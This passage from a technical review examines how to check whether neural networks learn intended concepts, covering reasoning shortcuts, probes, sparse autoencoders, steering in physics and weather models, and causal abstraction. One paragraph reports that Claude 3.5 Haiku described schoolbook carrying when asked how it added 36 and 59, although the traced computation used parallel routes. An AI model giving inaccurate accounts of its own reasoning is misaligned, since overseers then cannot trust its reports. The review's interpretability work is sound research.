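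The table gives the accuracy on single digits, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP combines a neural network with a logic solver, and Takemura and Inoue tested it with two ways of writing the same task. Their own method, MatLP, encodes the rules as matrices.

| System | Four sums | With 0+2 added | With 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, rules written as arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
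| NeurASP, rules listing digit pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, so a network that classifies 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 wrongly, as both shortcuts do, would have about 41% accuracy. This suggests that nearly all ten runs of NeurASP with arithmetic rules ended in a shortcut. Adding 0+2 left the correct mapping as the only solution, but a unique solution guarantees the right concepts only if training finds it. The average accuracy did not improve until the data contained more sums.

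The lowest scores have another explanation. Zeros make up 19.1% of the images, so a network that classifies every image as 0 would have exactly this accuracy, but it would get three of the four training sums wrong. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, which is also too low for any mapping that fits the sums, since every such mapping classifies 0 and 1 correctly. These results look more like failures to learn the task than shortcuts, as Takemura and Inoue describe them. Investigators should report label accuracy beside concept accuracy to distinguish the two, because a shortcut combines high label accuracy with low concept accuracy.

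Another measure, concept collapse, is the share of possible concept values that the network never uses. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half use only four of the five digits, so their collapse is 0.2. But in a task with four digits, a network that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 still uses all four, so its collapse is zero even though it labels every digit wrongly. A low value is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right.

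If there are no concept labels, the investigator can train several networks from different starting points and compare their concepts. All of them may predict the labels perfectly and still disagree about the concepts. One measure of their disagreement on an input $x$ is the entropy of their average prediction:

$$H\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of networks and $p_j(C \mid x)$ is the prediction of network $j$. If three of five networks are certain that an image shows a 0 and the other two are certain that it shows a 1, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If they all agree and are certain, it is zero.

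If networks that fit the labels learn different concepts, the task has shortcuts, but it can have shortcuts even if they all learn the same ones. With two equally likely mappings, five networks would all learn the same one about 6% of the time, and they would agree far more often if training favoured one shortcut. A majority vote is also an unreliable way to find the right meaning, since nearly all the NeurASP runs with arithmetic rules appear to have learned wrong digits.

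The confidence of a single network is an even weaker guide. Many predictors give each concept an independent probability, so they cannot represent certainty that an image contains a pedestrian or a red light along with uncertainty about which. If a network gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. If it gives the red light a probability of 1, the probability of "stop" is also 1. Training therefore rewards certainty even when the labels cannot determine which concept is right. Takemura and colleagues credit van Krieken and colleagues with showing that this independence assumption prevents models from representing their uncertainty correctly.

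### Rules satisfied by never asserting the premise

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is broken only when A is true and B is false. A network can satisfy it by never predicting A, without learning anything about B. In the driving task, the labels prevent this, because a network that never detected pedestrians or red lights would fail to predict "stop". The risk is greater when a rule replaces missing labels.

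Takemura and Inoue tested such a case with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead: if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. They then checked both parts of the rule on test images of 6.

| System | Upside-down 6 not classified as 9 | 6 classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
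| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| MatLP | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

Without the rule, the network classified two thirds of the upside-down sixes as 9, so it could have learned a lot from the rule. With the semantic loss, it satisfied the rule every time by no longer classifying any of them as 9, but it never recognised a 6. Although the rule was correct, adding it also lowered the network's accuracy across all ten digits from 88.4% to 76.1%.

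The slope of the loss helps explain this. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the premise and $q$ the probability that it gives to the conclusion. If the two are independent, the probability that the rule holds is

$$s = 1 - p(1-q)$$

Training can increase $s$ by lowering $p$ or by raising $q$. The slope with respect to $p$ is $-(1-q)$, and the slope with respect to $q$ is $p$. At first, $q$ is close to zero because no labelled image shows a 6, so lowering $p$ has the stronger effect. As $p$ falls, so does the slope with respect to $q$, which weakens the training signal for learning the digit.

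DeepStochLog, which builds its rules into a probabilistic grammar, and MatLP avoided this outcome on these images. But on USPS, a set of handwritten digits from the post, they recognised only 56.6% and 42.4% of the sixes, respectively. Takemura and Inoue attribute MatLP's success partly to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. However, the experiment does not isolate the cause, because NeurASP failed despite having the same kind of link and DeepStochLog succeeded with a different design.

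A satisfaction rate for an "if-then" rule is therefore not enough. The investigator also needs to know how often the network predicts the premise when it is true, and how often it predicts the conclusion in those same cases. Measuring both requires some labelled examples, or inputs constructed to make the premise true.

### Extra information in a named concept

A concept bottleneck model also predicts named concepts before it predicts a label, but it learns the step from concepts to labels instead of using fixed rules. Developers usually train it on examples labeled with those concepts. A person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and let the model recalculate the label.

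Such a model can have accurate concepts and still pass other information through them, a problem called leakage. Suppose a car should slow down on a wet road, but its model has only one concept, "red light". On images without a red light, the network could return 0.02 when the road is dry and 0.10 when it is wet. Both values round to 0, or "no red light", so concept accuracy is perfect. The label layer can still separate the two values and learn to predict "slow down" for 0.10. If a person then corrects 0.10 to 0, the car no longer slows down on the wet road, although the correction concerned only the light.

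Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the label layer exposes this kind of leakage. In the example, the model would then treat wet and dry roads alike, and its label accuracy would fall. A drop does not prove leakage, because intermediate values can also reflect uncertainty about a concept, so the investigator should repeat the comparison on images whose concepts are clear. Rounding does not remove information that the network encodes in the yes-or-no answers themselves, but those answers would then sometimes be wrong, which would lower concept accuracy.

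Without concept labels, the meanings of the concepts are even less certain when the model learns both the concepts and the rule that maps them to labels. If the network swaps two concepts, the label layer can learn the rule with the same two swapped. The predicted labels then stay correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the error, even if the rule treats the two concepts differently.

### What the remedies cost and guarantee

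The table compares the main remedies. Its last column uses the earlier example of the digits 0 to 3, where the training sums 0+3 and 1+2 allow 16 mappings.

| Remedy | Cost | Guarantee | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Up to every combination of concepts | Complete labels leave only the intended meaning | 1, with labels for 0 and 1 |
| Prototypes (a few labelled examples per concept) | A small number of labels | As good as full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters | 1 |
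| Further tasks with the same concepts | New labels for each task | Depends on the tasks | 4 with products, 1 with products and comparisons |
| Additional rules | Expert time | Depends on the rules | Not applicable, since addition is fixed |
| Reconstruction of the image from its concepts | A larger model and more training | Different concepts cannot merge, but can trade places | 8 |
| Entropy maximisation (encouraging use of all concepts) | Very little | None | No guaranteed reduction |

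Concept labels give the strongest guarantee, and a list of the possible mappings can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the digit example, labelling images of 0 also determines the answer for 3, and labelling images of 1 determines the answer for 2. When concepts appear together in one scene, a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations but give the wrong concepts for the others. Processing each object separately reduces this risk, but it requires inputs whose objects can be separated.

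Further tasks need to be chosen carefully. The overview by Marconato and colleagues recommends training on products as well as sums, and claims that this leaves only the intended mapping in an example with 4+5 and 3+2. This is incorrect, because sums and products do not depend on order, so a network could swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 and still predict both results. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, removes this ambiguity.

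Adding rules can take little effort when an expert knows which ones are needed. In the driving task, the expert could specify that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the data contain pedestrians in front of green lights, and the network recognises green lights correctly, this rule prevents it from mistaking these pedestrians for red lights.

The evidence is least encouraging for realistic images. The overview reports that concept labels, prototypes, entropy maximisation and generating concept labels from the rules have all been tested on BDD-OIA, which uses real driving scenes, and that none of them prevented all shortcuts.

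Takemura and colleagues also tested an automatic repair without training a network. Whenever their algorithm found a shortcut, it fixed one output to its intended concept and searched again. MNIST-Half needed one such constraint. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every output, which amounted to specifying every concept. They report that the method failed on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR within 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the algorithm, because each round fixes a new output, and SDD-OIA has only 21 outputs and CLE4EVR only 8.

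## Looking for the specified quantities inside the network

A neuro-symbolic predictor has outputs named after its concepts, so an investigator knows where to look for them, but most networks have no such labels. Suppose hydrologists specify that a river's flow depends on soil moisture. An LSTM that predicts the flow well may represent soil moisture in a single activation, spread it over hundreds or not represent it at all. The investigator has to find the quantity before testing whether the network uses it.

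The weakest evidence that a network computes a specified quantity is a correlation between the quantity and an activation. Intervening on the activation can show that it affects the output. The evidence is strongest when the intervention changes the output in the way the specification requires. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions than their type of evidence supports.

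### Readout probes

To test the LSTM for soil moisture with a readout probe, an investigator would take four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many catchments and days, and record its activations $h$ beside an independent measurement $s$ of soil moisture.
2. Set aside some whole catchments for testing. Neighbouring days are so similar that test days picked at random would be near copies of the training days.
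3. Fit a simple formula, such as $\hat s = w \cdot h + b$, to the remaining data without changing the network.
4. Compare $\hat s$ with $s$ in the catchments set aside.

A good match can have several causes, and each needs its own control. A probe with hundreds of adjustable weights can fit accidental patterns, so the investigator repeats the procedure with the values of $s$ shuffled among the days, which should make the match disappear. But shuffling single days also destroys the seasons, so any activation that follows the seasons will match the real values much better than the shuffled ones. A fairer control pairs each year's activations with the soil moisture of a different year, which preserves the seasons.

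The information may also come directly from the inputs, since even a network with random weights passes on much of its input. The baseline is therefore an untrained network, as with the inductive bias probe.

Finally, the probe may calculate the quantity itself. Vorticity, the local rotation of a fluid, is $\partial v/\partial x - \partial u/\partial y$ in a two-dimensional flow with velocity components $u$ and $v$. On a grid, this is a weighted sum of the velocities at neighbouring points, so a linear probe that can read those velocities can produce the vorticity even if the network never calculates it. A linear probe cannot square the velocities to get kinetic energy, but a small neural network used as a probe can. Fitting the same probe to the raw inputs shows how well it can calculate the quantity without the network.

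A probe that passes all these controls still shows only that the information is present. Suppose the LSTM's last layer has two activations, one that follows recent rain and one that follows soil moisture, and the network predicts flow as three times the first. The probe recovers soil moisture perfectly, but the soil moisture activation has no effect on the prediction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite similar results in language models, which encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. In these experiments, a probe's accuracy did not track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour.

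To test whether the network uses soil moisture, the investigator can add $\delta\, w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the activations, which raises the probe's reading by $\delta$, and run the rest of the network. If the predicted flow changes, the network uses something in that direction, though it may be another quantity that correlates with soil moisture. If the network uses soil moisture as specified, the same storm should produce more runoff when the reading is higher, by roughly the specified amount. If the flow does not change, the network may still use soil moisture, because later layers can compensate for the change or read the quantity from other activations.

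### Sparse autoencoders and PhysSAE

A probe can only find a quantity that someone has measured or calculated. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It learns a set of directions $d_k$, called features, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, and most strengths are zero for any given input. The method is useful because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, while a feature may respond to just one. After training, the investigator compares the features with known quantities. In a single-feature intervention, they then change one $z_k$, leave the rest of $h$ unchanged and observe the output.

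In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) applied this method to PINNs, which are networks trained to satisfy a differential equation. They trained three networks from different starting points for each of six problems, and three autoencoders for each network. The six problems cover five equations, because two of them are convection at different speeds. Each autoencoder represents the 128 activations in its network's last hidden layer as 512 features.

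They then looked for the feature that best correlated with each of several physical quantities, such as the solution's size or slope. They calculated these quantities from exact or high-resolution solutions rather than from the PINN's output. This was a sound choice, because the output is a weighted sum of the same activations and would correlate with them anyway.

For the intervention, they removed the best feature's contribution from the activations and measured the smallest share of the domain that contains 80% of the resulting change in the output. They repeated this with three other methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; independent component analysis (ICA), which finds statistically independent directions; and a sparse linear dictionary, which resembles the autoencoder but allows negative strengths.

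| Problem | Error of the solution | Highest correlation | Share of domain, autoencoder | Share, PCA | Share, sparse linear dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.5% | 0.890 | 16.5% | 70.0% | 27.8% |
| Schrödinger | 11.9% | 0.920 | 17.9% | 40.6% | 31.2% |
| Burgers | 20.7% | 0.804 | 37.4% | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| Convection, speed 1 | 26.6% | 0.872 | 36.6% | 54.6% | 42.3% |
| Allen-Cahn | 93.0% | 0.692 | 47.6% | 57.6% | 41.2% |
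| Convection, speed 30 | 95.1% | 0.951 | 37.3% | 74.5% | 29.2% |

The effects were 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated than with PCA, and the ratios for ICA fall within this range. Patil and colleagues conclude that PINNs develop physically structured representations with a localised causal role.

The highest correlation, 0.951, comes from the network with the worst solution. Its feature follows $x-30t$, which stays constant for a point moving with the wave. Patil and colleagues infer that the network learned this invariant even though it failed to solve the equation. But $x-30t$ is a simple combination of the network's two inputs, and if $x$ runs from −1 to 1 and $t$ from 0 to 1, time accounts for 99.6% of its variance. A feature that tracked only time would score nearly as well, and such a feature would be unsurprising in a failed network whose wave fades over time.

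Their control does not rule this out. They shuffled the physical quantities across the domain 500 times, and the real correlations were far higher than the shuffled ones. But shuffling turns a smooth pattern into noise, so almost any smooth feature would pass this test. They did not test an untrained network, whose features would also be smooth because its activations are smooth functions of $x$ and $t$.

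The intervention adds less than it seems to. Because the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, removing feature $k$ changes it by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot d_k)$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ contains the output weights. The second factor is the same number everywhere, so the map of the effect is just the feature's own map, rescaled. A match between the two is guaranteed by arithmetic. The concentration of the effect measures how sparse the feature is, and the autoencoder's training rewards sparsity while PCA does not. The sparse linear dictionary, which also rewards it, gave more concentrated effects than the autoencoder on three of the six problems, although the text of the paper puts the autoencoder first on all six.

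Patil and colleagues also compared each chosen feature with ten others of similar average strength. By their definition, a negative difference means the chosen feature has the more concentrated effect. The average difference is positive for four problems, but the text presents positive values as successes. Either the table has the wrong signs or the chosen features did worse than the comparison features on those four problems.

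The features are also unstable. For two autoencoders trained on the same network from different starting points, the average cosine similarity between best-matched features was only 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. About 1.5% of the matches exceeded 0.7. The descriptions are not very sparse either, since 77 to 141 features were typically active at a point, about as many as the network's 128 original activations.

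PhysSAE therefore provides correlational evidence that some features resemble physical quantities. This resemblance is plausible for the heat and Schrödinger equations, which the networks solved fairly well. A causal test would need to change an earlier layer, where the formula above does not already determine how the rest of the network responds.

### Physical structure in weights and learned representations

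Patil and colleagues examined activations partly because an earlier study had found no sign of physics in a network's weights. That study, *Is the end of insight in sight?* (Tucny, Durve and Succi, 2025), examined a PINN for a thin gas flowing around cylinders. The Boltzmann equation, which describes how molecules move and collide, governs this flow. The network receives a position and a measure of how thin the gas is, and returns the velocity, pressure and stresses. It learned mainly from simulated data, and the physics terms in the loss had a combined weight of 10% relative to the data.

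When engineers solve an equation of this kind on a grid, each point interacts mostly with its neighbours, so the matrix of interactions has its large entries near the diagonal. Tucny and colleagues thought a trace of this pattern might appear in the network's weights. Instead, the weights in each layer followed a nearly Gaussian distribution, with small but statistically significant deviations. They concluded that the network makes its predictions using an internal representation fundamentally different from that of a traditional simulation.

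This conclusion does not follow from the test, because a distribution of weights does not show where each weight is in the matrix. Randomly rearranging the entries of a banded matrix would destroy the band but leave the distribution unchanged. There is also little reason to expect a band, because the network processes one position at a time and its hidden units do not correspond to points on a grid. The order of these units is arbitrary, so renumbering them would scramble the matrix without changing any prediction. The study does not compare activations with physical quantities or change anything inside the network, so it provides no correlational or causal evidence about what the network represents.

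In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion from networks trained to reproduce nuclear data. They argue that a large network can learn an interpretable representation with only a few dimensions, and the concepts they extracted from it agree surprisingly well with established nuclear physics.

Such agreement is correlational. It supports Kitouni and colleagues' conclusion that physicists can get useful ideas about a problem from a trained network, since they can test those ideas separately, but it does not establish that the network uses the concepts as physicists do. Removing a concept from the activations can help test this. For example, nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons tend to be more tightly bound than their neighbours. If a direction in the activations represents this evenness, removing it should eliminate the zigzag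 in the predicted binding energies and preserve the smooth trend. The result may also differ between networks. Kitouni and colleagues note that networks trained on simple arithmetic can learn different algorithms depending on their starting weights and settings.

### Vorticity in a foundation model

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. It was trained on simulations of 19 kinds of system. Two groups looked inside it for a representation of rotation, one using correlations and the other using interventions.

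In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on a middle layer of Walrus. They studied shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They ranked the features by how closely each one's total strength followed the flow's enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole domain.

The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then shuffled the enstrophy values among the time steps and set a threshold of 0.30, the 99th percentile of the shuffled correlations. In the unshuffled data, about 10% of the features exceeded this threshold according to their text, or 6% according to the caption of their histogram, which is more than a thousand features either way. Enstrophy may be spread over all of them, but many features may also drift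 during the simulation as enstrophy does, and the shuffling test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Maps of the features were also hard to interpret. At an early time step, some features marked similar regions in two different simulations, but these patterns soon faded or moved. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald suggest that Walrus may smooth the flow too much, which would leave less structure to represent later. This explanation fits their set-up poorly, because they started every prediction from the true simulation rather than from Walrus's earlier output.

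They conclude that people should be cautious about claims that such models have learned physics. Their correlational evidence supports this caution, but it does not show that Walrus lacks a representation of vorticity. They examined one layer with one kind of autoencoder, and a readout probe trained on local vorticity might have detected a representation that their ranking missed.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, intervened in Walrus directly. They averaged its final-layer activations over simulations with vortices and over simulations of smooth flow, and subtracted the second average from the first:

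$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{vortex}} - \bar h_{\text{smooth}}$$

They then added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the activations at every step of a new prediction. Subtracting $\Delta$ prevented vortices from forming, and adding it produced vortices in a smooth flow. The second result is more informative because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so an intervention that set these changes to zero would also have prevented vortices from forming in an initially smooth flow.

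Similar directions made the fluid more or less diffusive and events happen earlier or later. Some directions also worked in other systems. The vortex direction from shear flow increased rotation along the shock fronts of a compressible gas and turned small moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction.

These experiments establish a causal effect, but it is less clear that the direction plays the role of vorticity. The original $\Delta$ has separate values for each position, so it contains a rough map of where the vortices were, and adding it just before the output could copy that map onto the flow. Fear and colleagues also tried a version averaged over all positions, which cannot do this because it shifts every point in the same way. It still produced a vortex, though a smaller and less well-formed one, even when added more strongly. This result is better evidence than the original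 that Walrus represents rotation in general.

The pressure field gives another reason for doubt. Subtracting the original $\Delta$ from a smooth flow should have flattened it, but instead swapped its regions of high and low pressure. Subtracting the averaged version did not swap them. Fear and colleagues judged the altered flows mainly by eye and leave open whether they are physically valid. Computing a residual would be a better test. For example, the fluid in the shear flow is incompressible, so $\partial u/\partial x + \partial v/\partial y$ should stay near zero after the intervention.

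They also did not try random directions of the same size. This matters most for the chemical reaction, which forms spirals by itself under other conditions and might do so after many kinds of disturbance. Their results show that simple directions can control Walrus, but provide weaker support for the claim that it has learned genuine physical principles.

An intervention provides even less evidence if nobody observes the output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction to a video model can raise or lower the model's internal signals of physical plausibility, but the effect on the video remains untested. Moving activations along a probe's direction changes that probe's reading by construction, so a change in internal signals does not establish that the model uses the information to produce a video.

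### Cyclones in a weather model

The weather model GraphCast learned from 40 years of reconstructed global weather. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers and checked the results of an intervention against physical laws.

They first looked for tropical cyclones. For each feature, they fitted a probe that used only that feature to predict whether a point on the globe lay inside a labelled cyclone. The probe on the best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. F1 is high only if the probe finds most cyclone points and raises few false alarms.

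The score of 0.01 is well above chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette describe it as essentially random. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so random guessing would score about 0.0002. A probe that found 90% of the cyclone points and wrongly flagged only 2% of the other points would score about 0.009. Single activations may therefore contain useful information about cyclones, although the feature isolates cyclones far better. A probe that used all 512 activations at each point would be a fairer comparison.

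They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and yearly cycles too, so the cycles in the trained model's features are not evidence of learning. In a visual comparison, the trained model's features matched weather patterns more closely, while the random model's mostly marked fixed regions.

Two features in GraphCast followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of the model. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation. Because many quantities rise and fall once a year, the evidence would be more convincing if the features also followed the ice in years when it was unusually extensive or sparse for the season.

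The intervention multiplied the strength of the cyclone feature by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Larger factors produced a stronger storm. The largest made the storm grow without limit, but at the other factors it kept roughly the same path and weakened over land. Other tropical cyclones responded similarly. These results are clear evidence that the feature has a causal effect on the forecast.

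They then tested whether the altered storms obeyed the physics of real ones. Around the eye of a cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference approximately balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the eye, $v$ the wind speed around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye, increasing a 50 metre-per-second wind by 10% requires a pressure slope about 20% steeper. An intervention that only increased the wind would break this balance. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure changed together and the balance held. The forecasts also largely conserved mass and kept the normal relation between pressure and the weight of the air above.

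This comes closest to agreement with a specified role, but the eight layers after the altered one may have corrected an unrealistic change. The balance would then reflect GraphCast's general tendency to produce consistent weather and be weak evidence about what the cyclone feature does. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge this possibility. Altering an unrelated feature in the same place would help to test it, because a balanced result there too would suggest that the later layers were responsible.

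The feature might also represent strong rotation of any kind, since amplifying rotation would strengthen a hurricane in the same way. To separate the two, an investigator could check whether the feature stays weak in a winter storm with similar winds but a cold centre. (The specification would have to state that difference, which a rule about wind and pressure alone does not.)

Changing one feature can also miss a quantity that the network does use. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to shift the timing of the vortices that a trained network predicts behind a cylinder. Scaling, shifting or fixing individual features ranged from having no effect to ruining the prediction. The timing of an oscillation depends on two features together, which behave like $a\cos\theta$ and $a\sin\theta$. Scaling one of them distorts the cycle,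 while advancing it by an angle $\varphi$ requires changing both:

$$(a\cos\theta,\ a\sin\theta) \rightarrow (a\cos(\theta+\varphi),\ a\sin(\theta+\varphi))$$

Changing pairs of autoencoder features in this way reduced the error relative to the desired timing by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for the same method with PCA and 4.1% with the raw activations. The researchers adjusted the shifts to reduce this error, so the result shows that the pairs can causally control the timing. An investigator who tested only one feature at a time might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use these features.

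## Comparing the network's steps with the specified steps

The interventions in weather and fluid models changed one quantity at a time. A specified procedure also states how quantities depend on one another. A network can contain all the specified quantities and still combine them in a different order, or reach the answer without using them. To detect this mismatch, the investigator has to compare causes and effects in the network with those in the specification.

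The main theory for this comparison is causal abstraction. The investigator writes the specification as a small causal model, which lists the variables and gives a rule for calculating each one from the others. They then map each variable to a site, which is one or more of the network's activations. The specification is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing its site.

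### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose the specification adds three numbers by first computing $S = a+b$ and then $S+c$. A network that adds $b$ and $c$ first would still give the right sum for every input, so detecting the difference takes more than checking its outputs. An investigator can use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the value at the site thought to hold $S$ from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. They then make the same swap in the specification and compare the two outputs.

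| | Specification | Network that adds $b$ and $c$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | $S=3$, output 6 | Site holds 5, output 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 7) | $S=9$, output 16 | Site holds 12, output 16 |
| Base with the source's value | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |

Other wrong results would also be informative. If the network encoded $S$ at the site but didn't use it, the output would stay at 6, even though a readout probe would find $S$ there. If the site carried everything about the input, the swap would produce the source's answer, 16.

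A single swap can mislead. With the source (4, 5, 6), both procedures give 12, and they always agree when $a-c$ is the same in the base and the source. The investigator therefore tests many pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = P\left(\text{network output after the swap} = \text{specification output after the swap}\right)$$

The probability is over pairs of base and source inputs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are random digits from 0 to 9, the network that adds $b$ and $c$ first has an ordinary accuracy of 100% but an IIA of 6.7%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input.

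The difference is often smaller. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that is correct on all four combinations. Its specification has two intermediate variables, each of which can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs. Six of the 32 swaps give the wrong output, so the IIA is 81.25%. This score overstates the match, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and a site with no effect on the output passes all of those. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore counts only the pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

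When interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is just below 100%, a more complicated procedure that reproduces the network's mistakes would match the network better. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the simpler procedure may still be the better explanation, because it can explain a wrong answer as the result of a wrong intermediate value.

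### Finding the site

Investigators rarely know in advance where a network stores $S$. Early studies tried many possible locations in turn, but a layer with 1,000 activations has about half a million pairs of activations to try, and a network may spread $S$ over all 1,000.

Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, replaces this trial and error with training. It looks for a rotation of the layer's activations after which a few of the new coordinates act as the variable:

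1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates to swap.
2. Rotate the activations from the base and source runs with the same matrix.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to make the outputs match the specification, without changing the network's weights.
5. Measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

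Researchers often test the method on hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects and has to decide whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether these two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search found no groups of individual activations that matched these steps in a trained network, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the steps.

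If the search fails, the network may still follow the specification, because the variable could be in another layer, need more coordinates, or have a form that no rotation can isolate. A successful search is stronger evidence, but the search trains the mapping to produce a match, which later turned out to be a serious weakness.

Causal scrubbing, a variant that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, focuses on changes that should make no difference. The investigator replaces the activation at a site with one from another input that has the same value of the specified variable. They also replace every activation that the specification treats as irrelevant with one from a random input. If the specification is correct, the network's performance should not drop.

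For example, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 9) both have $S=3$, so copying the site's value from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6. In the network that adds $b$ and $c$ first, the copy changes the site from 5 to 12 and the output becomes 13. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant activations is necessary because a site that the network never uses would otherwise pass. The score is an average over the data, so it can hide rare failures.

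### Networks that add in unexpected ways

Modular addition is a well-studied case in which networks with the same accuracy follow different procedures. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 gives 3. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network represented each number $n$ as a point on several circles, at the angle

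$$\theta_n = \frac{2\pi k n}{p}$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number that differs between the circles. It then added the angles of $a$ and $b$ with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and found that other networks used a different one, the pizza. The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4. If both numbers are 10, the midpoint is at 10, directly opposite 4. Both pairs sum to 8 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the line determines the answer.

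This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which lies on every line. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers carry only a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Networks that use the clock procedure and networks that use the pizza procedure both place the numbers on circles, so finding the circles with a readout probe does not show which procedure a network uses. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two partly by the score the network gives to the correct answer. This score depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in the pizza procedure, but hardly does in the clock procedure. Small changes to the architecture or the training settings could change which procedure a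 network learned, and some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

Large language models also add in ways that their users might not expect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One route through the model estimated the sum, while a parallel route used the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit was 5. Together, the two routes gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

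The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of its procedure. The model may have learned to explain addition from human texts and learned to perform it separately. The traced routes are approximate because the researchers replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They supported their main findings with interventions on the original model.

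### When the mapping creates the match

A search for a site can succeed even if the network does not follow the specified steps. Suppose the network that adds $b$ and $c$ first has three activations in its hidden layer, $h_1=a$, $h_2=b+c$ and $h_3=c$, and returns $h_1+h_2$. It never uses $h_3$. An investigator can describe the same layer with three other coordinates:

$$u = h_1+h_2-h_3, \qquad v = h_3, \qquad w = h_1$$

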